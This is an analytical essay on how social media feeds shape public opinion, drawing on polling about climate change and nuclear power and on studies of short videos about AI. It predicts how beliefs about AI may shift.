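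The effects of industry campaigns are harder to separate from those of the parties. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, concluded in 2022 that "vested economic and political interests" had organised and financed misinformation about climate change in the United States, as *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes. From 1989 to 2002, for example, oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Democratic leaders probably talk about climate change most when they propose laws on it, which is also when companies have most reason to campaign against them. Industry campaigns may therefore have caused some of the backlash that Merkley and Stecula attribute to Democrats.

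*Information Integrity about Climate Science* (Elbeyi, Bruhn Jensen and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, concludes that misleading information is obstructing and delaying the response to climate change. Feeds may play only a small part in this, since companies and politicians had already spread such information for decades through newspapers, television and lobbying.

The megastudy adds another reason to doubt that persuasive messages alone divided the parties. If the same message moves Democrats and Republicans by about the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. Feeds could widen it only by showing the two groups different things. The audit by Pecher and colleagues found that TikTok does this to some extent for politics, but the climate accounts in the same audit were shown hardly any climate videos. The polls in Merkley and Stecula's study end in 2014, three years before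 TikTok's international launch, so a larger effect since then is possible.

Political leaders now use the feeds too. In November 2022 Peterson interviewed Danielle Smith, who had just become premier of Alberta, Canada's main oil-producing province. In the video, which has 1.3 million views, he argues that making energy more expensive for the poor in the name of the environment is close to genocide. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the planet needs protecting, so the video could still carry adverts under Google's rule.

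## Nuclear power: fear older than feeds, and influencers who favour it

Americans feared nuclear power long before social media feeds existed. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it as more dangerous than cars before the accident at Three Mile Island. Support has since risen to around its highest recorded level, and much of the rise came while TikTok was spreading. Some of the best-known creators who talk about nuclear power want more reactors. So feeds don't always make people more afraid of a technology they already fear, though it's much harder to say whether feeds helped make nuclear power popular.

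### A film and three accidents

In March 1979 Columbia Pictures released *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant. Twelve days later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Krämer's *The Politics of Independence* calls this an "astonishing coincidence". The accident released little radiation and caused no known deaths.

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls from the months after the accident. In Harris polls, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, dipped when a presidential commission reported on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980. Yet people's views of safety hardly changed. In October 1978, 64% of Americans called nuclear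 plants very or somewhat safe, compared with 67% the week after the accident.

Gallup instead asked whether people would oppose a nuclear plant in their own area. Opposition rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979, and to 73% in June 1986, two months after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Most of the rise to 60% probably came before the Three Mile Island accident, since Harris had already found 56% opposed to a local plant in October 1978.

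The further rise to 73% took place over seven years that also included a build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, the researcher Eugene Rosa linked much of the growth in opposition to that build-up and thought Chernobyl had little effect. APS's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a 2001 essay in a physics newsletter, argues instead that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. Because the polls were taken years apart, they can't show which explanation is right.

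The American nuclear industry responded quickly to Chernobyl. Bisconti (2021), in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, describes testing messages overnight on 50 people. Within a week of the accident, the industry was running a newspaper advert explaining that American reactors, unlike Chernobyl's, had containment structures to keep radiation in. That May, 66% of Americans remembered hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants, and five years later 43% did.

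Ann Bisconti, who has polled on nuclear power for the industry since the 1980s, argues that accidents have mattered less to public support than whether people feel the country needs the energy. She overstates the case on Three Mile Island, writing that support for new plants took three years to drop, when supporters' lead in the Harris polls nearly vanished within weeks. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan fits her argument better. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reports that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy just before the accident and 57% a year after it.

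In Japan, by contrast, clear opposition to nuclear power rose from 20–30% before the accident to 70% some months after it, according to polls cited in *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (Sun, Kurosaki and McLellan, 2026). In the paper's own data, Google searches about nuclear plants fell to about half their peak within a week and to about 20% within five weeks. Many people evidently changed their minds and then stopped looking the subject up.

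There is less evidence that television makes people fear nuclear power than that accidents do. When HBO's drama *Chernobyl* came out in 2019, Davies (2019) warned in Physics World that its exaggerations about radiation could feed fear of nuclear energy. In Russia that year, only 30% of people thought a second Chernobyl could happen, down from 69% in 2000, according to The Moscow Times (2022). A sociologist at the polling organisation attributed the fall to the passing of the generation that remembered the accident. One poll can't show what effect the series had, but if it frightened Russians, it didn't reverse the decline since 2000.

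### Record support, depending on who asks

The longest-running American polls show different levels of support for nuclear energy, but they show that it has risen. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57% of Americans favoured it in 1994, 62% in 2010 and 61% in 2025, and that support was lowest in 2016, when a majority opposed it. Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) finds 77% in favour, which ties the record for a series that began in 1983 with about half in favour. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) covers views on building more plants. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) adds questions about national priorities and local plants.

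| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy | Gallup | 44% (2016) | 61% (2025) |
| Favour using nuclear energy | Bisconti | About half (1983) | 77% (2026) |
| Favour more nuclear plants | Pew Research Center | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear energy | Gallup | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| Would favour a plant in their area | Gallup | 40% (2007) | 45% (2026) |

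Gallup and Bisconti use almost identical wording for the question in the top two rows, but in spring 2025 Gallup found 61% in favour and the *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72%. Bisconti's figures include no undecided respondents and Gallup's include 4%, which explains at most four points of the eleven-point gap. The samples may explain more. Bisconti uses an online panel, and Bisconti Research acknowledges in *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, set up the programme. I would trust the trend in Bisconti's series more than its exact percentages.

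Much of this support is weak. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 30% strongly favoured nuclear energy and 5% strongly opposed it, leaving about two-thirds in between. Opinions like these change easily with the wording of the question. In polls after Three Mile Island, pollsters could shift opposition to new plants by 40 points by changing how much they said about safety in the question.

### A model, a beauty queen and a government laboratory

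Isabelle Boemeke, a Brazilian model living in California, began promoting nuclear power on her social media accounts in February 2020. She plays a character called Isodope, who wears green contact lenses and loud bodysuits and opens with what looks like a make-up or exercise tutorial before turning to nuclear power. One of her skincare products is a serum whose name is a sentence about fossil fuels taking over when a nuclear plant closes. She told Grist she wanted to "hack the algorithm" so that it would deliver something meaningful. Her approach suits a ranking system that rewards watch time, because viewers who would swipe away from a lecture on uranium may keep watching a skincare tutorial.

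Bloomberg's *Nukefluencers Are On a Quest to Push Clean Power From Reactors* profiled several others in 2023. Kaylee Cunningham, a nuclear engineering student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had more than 118,000 TikTok followers as Ms. Nuclear Energy. In her 15-second video "Why Nuclear Power is Better Than Your Ex", her first reason is that it's clean. Grace Stanke, also a nuclear engineering student, spent her year as Miss America promoting the industry. Eric Meyer, who runs the campaign group Generation Atomic, filmed himself asking tourists in Times Square about reactors.

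Their finances vary. Generation Atomic got about a third of its money from Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy site that researches advanced reactors, and the rest from donations and merchandise. Cunningham said she took nothing from nuclear groups. Stanke expected to join Constellation, the biggest American nuclear operator. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) later listed her as an engineer and "Clean Energy Advocate" at the company.

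Boemeke told Grist in 2020 that she had no vested interest in the technology. By 2025 she had invested in a nuclear start-up and pledged $10 million to nuclear projects, according to The Daily Climate's *From runway to reactor*. She and her husband, the Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, also gave $5 million to start a programme that aims to build reactors ten times faster, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Major philanthropic gift establishes Nuclear Scaling Initiative*. Her 2020 statement may well have been true at the time, but a viewer who knows only that no company pays her would not know that she could now profit from the industry's growth.

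Critics object to what the videos leave out. Kevin Kamps of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear told Bloomberg that it's easy to "bamboozle" people too young to remember past nuclear accidents, and that some fear of radiation is healthy.

### Who moves when an influencer talks about reactors

A 2023 experiment in Singapore, which has no nuclear plants, tested the effects of influencer videos about nuclear energy. The 251 participants first gave their own views on the topic. Each then saw a mock YouTube page with a video in which a fictitious influencer argued for nuclear energy, against it or both ways, along with comments agreeing with the influencer. Some pages showed many subscribers and views, a verification badge and a "trending" label, while others showed few subscribers and views and had no badge or label.

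Whether the influencer already agreed with the viewer mattered most. People who saw their own opinion repeated liked the video more than people who saw an opposing one, and held stronger views afterwards (1.91 against 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 3). Popularity alone made no significant difference to either result, but when the influencer disagreed with them, people were less willing to share a popular influencer's video than an obscure one's.

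Average support for nuclear energy rose from 3.04 to 3.16 on a six-point scale, a change that wasn't statistically significant. That average is a poor test of persuasion because it combines people who saw pro-nuclear videos with people who saw anti-nuclear ones, and their shifts could have cancelled out. The experiment is better evidence that influencers harden the views of people who already agree with them. A feed that shows Cunningham's jokes mainly to people who enjoy them would harden views more often than it changed them.

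### Could the influencers have done it?

Japan restarted nine reactors between 2015 and 2019, according to Sun, Kurosaki and McLellan, before Boemeke posted her first video about nuclear power. Yet when Bloomberg wrote in 2023 that nuclear influencers were helping to drive the industry's revival, the first concrete step it cited was Japan restarting reactors.

The size of the American shift also counts against this explanation. Support for more plants rose by 16 points in Pew's surveys between 2020 and 2025, and 14 of those points had come by 2023. A typical persuasive video shifts answers to a yes-or-no question by roughly four points. So if every American adult had watched one such video about nuclear power, and the effect had never worn off, it would explain about a quarter of the rise. Boemeke had about 29,000 Instagram followers in 2020. The calculation leaves out any effect influencers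 may have had by reaching journalists and politicians.

Boemeke considers keeping California's Diablo Canyon plant open her biggest accomplishment as an influencer. In an interview for *Fashioning Perceptions of Nuclear Energy* (Chatzis, 2023), she describes helping to organise a rally and sending the governor a letter signed by 80 experts and entrepreneurs. This was ordinary lobbying by a well-known person, and it may have worked better than her videos. But the state extended the plant's life in 2022 when officials feared blackouts, so the governor had a strong reason to act anyway.

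Energy worries are the main rival explanation. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022) concludes that long-run changes in support follow perceptions of energy scarcity more than they follow concern about climate change or the risks of nuclear power. Gallup suggests that cheap petrol lowered support in 2016 and that inflation may have raised it after 2021. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44% of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

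Scarcity doesn't fully explain recent support for nuclear power, however. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, yet support kept rising.

Climate concern probably explains some of the support among Democrats. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40% of those who wanted more plants gave clean or low-carbon energy as their main reason. But Republican support rose just as much as Democratic support, while Republicans were turning against wind and solar power. Leaders in both parties now back nuclear power, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have pledged to expand it because AI data centres need so much electricity. (Americans are less keen on the data centres. Seven in ten oppose having one built nearby, according to Gallup, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant.)

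If short videos had driven the change, young adults, who use TikTok most, should be among the strongest supporters of nuclear power. The polling is mixed. Among Republicans, 61% of those under 30 want more plants, compared with 75% of those 65 and over. But when Gallup asked about a local plant, 50% of adults under 35 were in favour, compared with 39% of those 55 and older. Age is only a rough test, because these figures measure levels of support, not changes in it. A survey that followed the same people for several years and recorded which nuclear videos they saw would be much more useful, but nobody seems to have run one.

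### The water from Fukushima

On 24 August 2023 the Tokyo Electric Power Company began releasing treated water from the wrecked Fukushima plant into the Pacific. Treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is part of the water itself, so the company dilutes the water with seawater before release. The company's limit is 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre, compared with the World Health Organization's guideline of 10,000 for drinking water. Samples from the first batch contained at most 63 becquerels per litre.

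The company estimated that people living nearby would receive no more than 0.00003 millisieverts a year, about as much as natural background radiation gives a person in seven minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the plan and declared in July 2023 that the effects would be negligible (Chitrakar, Moon and colleagues, 2025, *Predictors of public risk perception*). The plan would release at most 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year, well below what China's Qinshan nuclear plant has discharged in a year.

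China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the release began. Shoppers hoarded salt, though only about a tenth of the salt China eats comes from the sea. Koetse's *Japanese Restaurant in Shanghai Faces Backlash for Offering “Anti-Radiation” Meals* describes dozens of Weibo posts showing extreme examples of hoarding. On Weibo and the video app Douyin, users passed off old or unrelated footage of dead fish and dirty water as pictures of the release. No one seems to have counted these videos or measured their effect on viewers, so the best evidence comes from Weibo posts, which are mostly text.

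Chinese state media reported heavily on the release but don't seem to have controlled the reaction. Lin and Yu (2023), in *Extracting Signals of CCP Central Propaganda Behavior Using Weibo Data*, found that the subject peaked on the day of the release, at 6.85% of coverage across the platform. Within three to five days, the Communist Party's central accounts were cooling it down. Qin and Lee (2026), in *From environmental concerns to nationalist waves*, found in 56,526 posts that technical and environmental arguments at first competed with nationalist ones, which soon came to dominate. Ordinary users led the nationalist posting, while prominent accounts kept more to technical matters.

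That change of subject makes it hard to use posts as a measure of fear. Sun, Ren and Ge (2025), in *Local response to global risk*, used a language model to score the sentiment of 111,660 Weibo posts. Such scoring can rate an angry post about Japan's government as negatively as one from a parent who is afraid to buy fish. Some people did become more afraid, or at least more doubtful. According to 1619 Education, a physics student called Xiaofei trusted the safety standards until she saw many posts condemning Japan. She then began to question the scientific institutions behind the standards and cut her use of Japanese skincare products to a quarter of what it had been.

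Her doubts had some basis, because the IAEA promotes nuclear power as well as checking its safety. A month after the release began, the agency had Boemeke give the keynote at its scientific forum. But laboratories from China and South Korea later took part in its sampling, which gives people who distrust the agency a better reason to accept the measurements.

Trust also mattered in South Korea. *Role of government and information trust in public perception of environmental risk* (Eoh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a national survey in which people who trusted the government more saw less risk in the water. The link was weaker among people who thought the information they got wasn't exaggerated. Women, people on low incomes and workers in industries such as fishing and farming saw more risk. Party loyalty may explain some of the link between trust and perceived risk, since in 2023 the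 government accepted the IAEA's findings while the main opposition party campaigned against the release.

China's ban on Japanese seafood followed its relations with Japan more closely than tritium levels. Beijing partly lifted the ban in June 2025, when relations were improving, and stopped the imports again that November during a dispute over Taiwan.

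## What the three cases predict for AI

The cases of vaccines, climate change and nuclear power suggest five predictions about how short videos will affect beliefs about AI. Each prediction comes with a result that would count against it.

1. True but unrepresentative stories will change beliefs more than fabrications will. This comes from vaccines, where accurate headlines that cast doubt did far more damage than flagged misinformation because many more people saw them. The prediction concerns totals, so a single fake might still persuade more of its viewers than a single true story. It fails if someone multiplies reach by effect per view for AI videos and finds that staged or faked clips caused most of the change.

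2. Feeds will raise the salience of AI more than they change considered opinions, meaning opinions that people still give weeks later or when a pollster rewords the question. This comes mainly from climate change, where even the best-known messages had small effects on attitudes. It is the shakiest of the five, because feeds may have led some people to think about the climate less. It fails if lasting opinions about AI shift a lot while few more people name it as an important problem.

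3. Arguments will move to whatever forms platforms allow and reward. Climate denial on YouTube moved to claims that Google's rule doesn't cover, though mostly before the rule existed. The evidence on rewards is a little better, since the same climate communicators used more emotional words on TikTok than on YouTube. The prediction fails if AI creators keep making the same arguments after a platform changes its rules or payments.

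4. Party and industry leaders will decide whether opinion polarises. Republican doubts about climate change followed statements by Democratic leaders, while leaders of both parties came to back nuclear power and support rose among both sets of voters. It fails if voters split over AI before their leaders do, or if leaders split and voters don't follow.

5. Familiar use will soften fear, and a vivid accident could reverse that quickly. The claim about accidents comes from nuclear power, which lost support within weeks of Three Mile Island. The claim about use has less behind it, mostly Slovic's finding that people worry little about cars. It fails if fear grows among people who use AI regularly, and the claim about accidents fails if a serious one leaves opinion unchanged.

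### Where AI falls on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults by how they weigh AI's risks and benefits, describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. That would put AI near nuclear power on Slovic's scales, but the study assumes these traits rather than measuring them. It also draws on earlier evidence that people who find one technology threatening tend to fear others. A frightening AI clip may therefore mainly affect people who were already uneasy about technology.

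Dread and unfamiliarity may also be harder to separate than Slovic's work implied. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. A cluster of qualities centred on dread and fatality had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. Newness and lack of knowledge were tied to that cluster at least as strongly as to the next cluster, so it's hard to say how much AI's novelty contributes to fear on its own.

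*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked about 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, perceived benefit predicted people's overall judgement of a scenario better than perceived risk. Together they explained over 96% of the variation between scenarios. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference, so telling people that a disaster is improbable may not reassure them much.

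Individuals probably disagree much more than the 96% suggests, as they did in Slovic's original results. A companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), found that academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. The public gave risk half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it a third. If benefits count for this much, a clip of AI doing something useful could change a viewer's overall opinion more than a clip of it misbehaving.

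### Checks from crops, reactors and climate science

Genetically modified (GM) crops offer a partial check on the predictions because they weren't used to form them. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 history whose author has taken part in AI protests, reports that opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999. The crops arrived in March 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis, and news of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in February 1997. Neither event had any logical connection to GM food, so the event that turns people against AI might not involve AI.

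According to the same history, the hostile tone of newspaper coverage mattered more than its volume, which fits the idea that attention alone changes few opinions. Protesters also had allies in several governments, consistent with the prediction about leaders. But GM food, unlike AI, offered shoppers few obvious benefits.

Sentiment about nuclear power suggests how long a reversal might last. *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies* (L'Her, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) classified 26 million English-language tweets from 2009 to 2022. After an energy accident, sentiment typically recovered halfway in under three days, but after Fukushima this took 11.3 months. Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear plants in 2022 caused another sharp drop, but sentiment recovered quickly, perhaps because no radioactivity escaped.

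If AI follows this pattern, people would forget a misbehaving chatbot within a week, but an accident that injured people could make discussion more negative for a year. But tweets record only what people choose to post, and American polls showed no lasting drop in support for nuclear power after Fukushima.

Climate science is a comparison for the prediction about polarisation. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel of US adults to rate scientists on 13 items, using a five-point scale. Respondents rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, especially on whether their work has unintended consequences. But liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points on AI in 2025, compared with 1.32 on climate science in 2023.

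Ideology and media habits together accounted for 49% of the variation in views of climate scientists but only 7% for AI scientists. People with more exposure to social media viewed AI scientists slightly more favourably. This is a correlation, and it covers all social media, not just short-form content, but it doesn't suggest that feeds had mainly been spreading fear.

The partisan pattern in attitudes toward AI has since changed. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, found that conservatives were warier of AI in high-stakes tasks and linked this to dread. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, but a fixed conservative dread of AI would not easily explain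 that gap. Cues from politicians are a likelier explanation, though these polls can't show whether leaders or voters changed their views first.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead on which party voters trust to handle the issue. A few weeks later, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found a small Democratic lead.

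### Six ways in which AI differs

Most people have little direct contact with vaccines or reactors, but many use AI every day. They can check a clip about an ordinary chatbot against their own experience, which weakens prediction 1 for everyday claims. Daily use ought to strengthen prediction 5, but so far it hasn't. Walter and colleagues found no significant improvement in views of AI scientists between 2024 and 2025, as more Americans started using AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), more people called themselves knowledgeable about AI than in 2024, but the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Using a chatbot may teach people what it's good for without teaching them anything about AI's effects on jobs or human control.

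Ordinary death rates show why the Tribune's headline about the doctor was misleading, but no comparable rate exists for existential risk from AI, which is still a forecast. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists the absence of mass deaths so far among AI's differences from nuclear weapons. Researchers can therefore test prediction 1 on present harms, such as scams or bad medical advice, but not on extinction, because no one knows which stories about it are unrepresentative.

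The missing record probably strengthens prediction 2. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death and have poor intuition for exponential growth, and because the warnings don't connect to their own lives. A viewer might remember such a warning for weeks without changing their mind about any policy.

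Experts also disagree far more about AI than about vaccines or global warming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts' typical estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe is. This weakens prediction 1, because fact-checkers have no settled view to check a claim against. It strengthens prediction 4, because a viewer who can't tell which expert to believe may follow a politician instead.

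Americans divided over climate change even though scientists agreed about it. Still, the scientists' agreement was the most successful message in the climate megastudy, and AI campaigners have no similar consensus to cite, though they might one day. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which refers to a leading AI research conference, points out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently until sustained work through the IPCC brought them together.

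Someone who checks a frightening clip with several chatbots could wrongly conclude that experts agree about the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a question from a survey of AI researchers to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave.

AI's capabilities change within months, so a genuine clip of a chatbot failing can mislead people once a better model comes out. This strengthens prediction 1 by adding stories that were representative when filmed but no longer are. Public beliefs seem to lag behind AI's progress. Gallup found that Americans still rate AI below people on every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys. The share rating AI below people fell by only five to seven points for driving, financial advice and medical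 advice. Some of those judgements may be sound, but such a small change over three years of rapid progress suggests that many are out of date. Rapid change also weakens prediction 5. People could get used to cars because cars stayed much the same, but AI may become unfamiliar again before people get used to the last version.

Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Instagram, and both companies build and sell AI. Oil companies had to buy adverts to spread doubt about the climate, whereas Google and Meta control what billions of people see about the AI they sell. This strengthens prediction 4. It also strengthens prediction 3, because the firms writing the rules for AI videos have money at stake. However, they also earn money from alarming clips that hold people's attention, and nobody seems to have shown that a platform suppresses criticism of AI.

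AI ranks the videos in the feeds and can now make them too. This weakens prediction 1, because fabrications had little reach on Facebook in 2021 but might have much more now that they are easier to make. AI could also strengthen prediction 4 by making persuasion cheaper. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for each policy and can pay to shift opinion. The elite benefits from a divided public, because a small shift is then enough to produce a majority for either side when circumstances change. In the model, the public polarises faster as persuasion gets cheaper. The model contains no data on real voters, and it assumes that spending can shift opinion, which is doubtful on a large scale because most experiments find small effects.

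### The case against analogies

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly about weapons and regulation. They commonly note that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it advances unusually fast, and that governments have no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

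Vaccines, climate change and nuclear power cannot show how likely AI is to become controversial, because they are famous because people fought over them. Many technologies arrived without a lasting fight, and leaving them out makes conflict look like the normal result. This is a more serious objection than the differences between AI and the three cases, since any two technologies differ. The cases can still show what a controversy looks like.

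AI also covers too many technologies for a single precedent to predict opinion on all of them. The same person may welcome a translation app, distrust a medical chatbot and dread autonomous weapons. Vaccines might be a good guide to opinion on the chatbot, and nuclear power to opinion on the weapons.

People also pick analogies that suit their conclusions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites the antinuclear movement as a warning of what fear could do to AI, while *Go Mobilize* studies the GM protests to learn how campaigners might win a pause in AI development. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* thinks both cases are misleading, because neither the nuclear nor the GM industry could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and suggests railways as a closer match.

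Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, for instance by showing which policies not to copy. There is also little direct research on AI to use instead of analogy. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found many studies of how people perceive AI's risks, but no systematic research on how those perceptions form.

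The objections don't apply equally to all five predictions. Predictions 1, 2 and 3 concern how feeds and viewers behave, so they could hold even if AI is nothing like a reactor. Prediction 4 assumes only that voters take cues on AI as they do on other subjects. Prediction 5 depends most on AI resembling older technologies, and its claim that using a technology reduces fear of it fits the evidence so far least well.

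## What short videos say about AI's dangers and abilities

Warnings that AI could end humanity are a small part of what people watch about AI. Jokes, visual effects and tips on using chatbots get far more views. Many people also watch AI-generated videos that never mention AI.

### Twenty-five thousand videos

The best overview is Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, a newsletter article from June 2026. The team searched YouTube and TikTok for videos from 2026 that matched keywords for positive or negative opinions of AI, and collected about 25,000 with more than two billion views in total. The creators included influencers, people posting jokes, news channels and educators.

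The team transcribed the videos and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, classify them in three passes. The first pass removed videos that weren't really about AI and noted which side the others took. The second rechecked those decisions more strictly, and the third gave each video a topic from a fixed list. The team calibrated the process against samples they had checked by hand and also watched many of the videos themselves.

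After watching the videos, the researchers decided that "positive" and "negative" were misleading labels and called the two sides adopters and resisters instead. Adopter videos show people using AI approvingly, often without arguing for it, while resister videos object to it. Adopter videos outnumbered resister videos by about 3 to 1.

The team weighted the topics by views. The last column below is a rough estimate of each topic's share of all views, assuming that adopter videos also got about three-quarters of them.

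| Topic | Side | Share of that side's views | Rough share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | Adopter | 43% | 32% |
| Career and productivity | Adopter | 25% | 19% |
| Creative tools | Adopter | 15% | 11% |
| Education and learning | Adopter | 8% | 6% |
| AI companions | Adopter | 4% | 3% |
| Breakthrough science | Adopter | 1% | 1% |
| Creative theft | Resister | 22% | 6% |
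| Deepfakes and misinformation | Resister | 19% | 5% |
| Job losses | Resister | 13% | 3% |
| General dislike of AI | Resister | 13% | 3% |
| Existential risk | Resister | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | Resister | 6% | 2% |

Typical adopter videos show dancing pandas, a Game of Thrones scene remade with AI, or someone who got a debt plan from ChatGPT. By one estimate, videos about using AI to find work or get more done had nearly six times as many views as videos about losing work to AI.

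Unlike AI companies' warnings about office work, many videos about job loss are personal, and they often blame a particular person, such as Mark Zuckerberg, or a group, such as Silicon Valley's "tech bros". On TikTok, they often concern manual and service jobs. Artists are the best organised of the people resisting AI. They share hashtags such as #noAI, encourage people to commission work from one another and coordinate requests to take AI content down.

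Videos about existential risk mostly repeat what well-known people have said, above all Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. Others retell news, such as the story that Anthropic's Mythos model was too dangerous to release, which one TikTok creator illustrated with the film villain Ultron. Some popular videos about data centres exaggerate wildly. One warns that bottled water won't exist in a couple of years, and another tells viewers to delete ChatGPT because polar bears are dying.

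A share as small as existential risk's two per cent depends heavily on a few videos and on which months the sample covers. Two per cent of two billion views is 40 million, and Spartz's "murder" video alone got a quarter of that. One more video that popular would noticeably raise the share.

### How solid the 3 to 1 lead is

A keyword search finds only videos that use the chosen words, so the number found on each side depends partly on which words were chosen. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of food scares on TikTok, cautions that its keyword sample was not a random sample of food videos and that labelling mistakes by its language model tend to blur differences between groups. If the models in the AI study made random mistakes, the adopters' true lead would be larger than 3 to 1, but if they mistook sarcasm for enthusiasm, it would be smaller.

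The sample is also tiny compared with everything people watch, since YouTube Shorts alone gets about a hundred times as many views in a day. One Indian channel of AI-generated monkey videos, Bandar Apna Dost, had 2.07 billion views by October 2025, according to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, roughly as many as the whole sample. A search for opinions about AI could easily miss videos like these because AI is not their subject.

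Views don't show approval either. One reader of the Free Systems article noted that a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints counts the same as one that people loved. The reader suspects that the 3 to 1 ratio measures what is profitable to make. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, quotes a BBC reporter who observed that comments attacking an AI-generated post often get far more likes than the post.

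Another reader objected to counting memes as favourable, since someone can use AI to make a joke without thinking well of it. Without the memes, the lead falls to about 1.7 to 1. Deepfake videos, in turn, may be wrongly counted as unfavourable. A video that teaches people to expose a scammer by asking for a "3-finger test" warns about fraud, and its creator may use AI every day. Leaving out both categories gives a lead of about 2 to 1, so adopters stay ahead under either objection. These figures again assume that the 3 to 1 ratio holds for views.

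The results combine TikTok with YouTube and don't separate short clips from long videos, so they can't show whether Shorts and TikTok have the same mix. They also don't separate adverts from other videos, and an older study suggests that adverts could make up much of the adopter side.

### Adverts, students and company explainers

*It's not about laziness, it's about efficiency* (Literat, De Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2026) examines American TikToks about AI and college. The researchers used TikTok's official data service to find posts from July 2023 to June 2024 and analysed 980 of them. They took the ten most-liked posts from each month and picked the rest at random.

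Adverts for AI tools made up 49% of the posts, and ordinary posts about AI and education made up 18%. Another 13% showed AI-generated content, such as pictures of college mascots. The remaining 19% were off-topic and mostly used popular hashtags to attract viewers. Most of the adverts came from self-described students, and very few carried the label that TikTok requires. The adverts included 86 for apps that promised to turn photos of clothed women into nudes. These were all posted in September 2023 and were still online a year later.

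The ordinary posts drew nearly 100 comments each on average, compared with 11 for the adverts, so a count of videos can exaggerate the influence of marketing. Still, some marketing language had reached the comments, where one ordinary user defended AI with the line that became the paper's title.

Few videos discussed AI's risks. When commenters raised a concern, it was usually about privacy, and mistaken explanations of how AI works often went uncorrected. One person coded each video. The data are more than two years old, from a time when schools were still deciding what to make of ChatGPT. These patterns may have changed, particularly because young adults have become much more negative about AI in Gallup's polls.

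Better evidence on YouTube may come from Tina Law, a sociologist at UC Davis who is building a database of more than 50,000 AI videos posted there between 2019 and 2025. Law wants to know what the videos explain, whom viewers treat as experts and how they respond in the comments. Only preliminary impressions are available so far, according to the university. The videos include lessons on machine learning, guides to starting a business with AI, and explainers produced entirely by AI. Others come from companies that develop AI, including Google. Law sees a possible conflict of interest in these, because an explainer can affect whether viewers think AI needs regulating.

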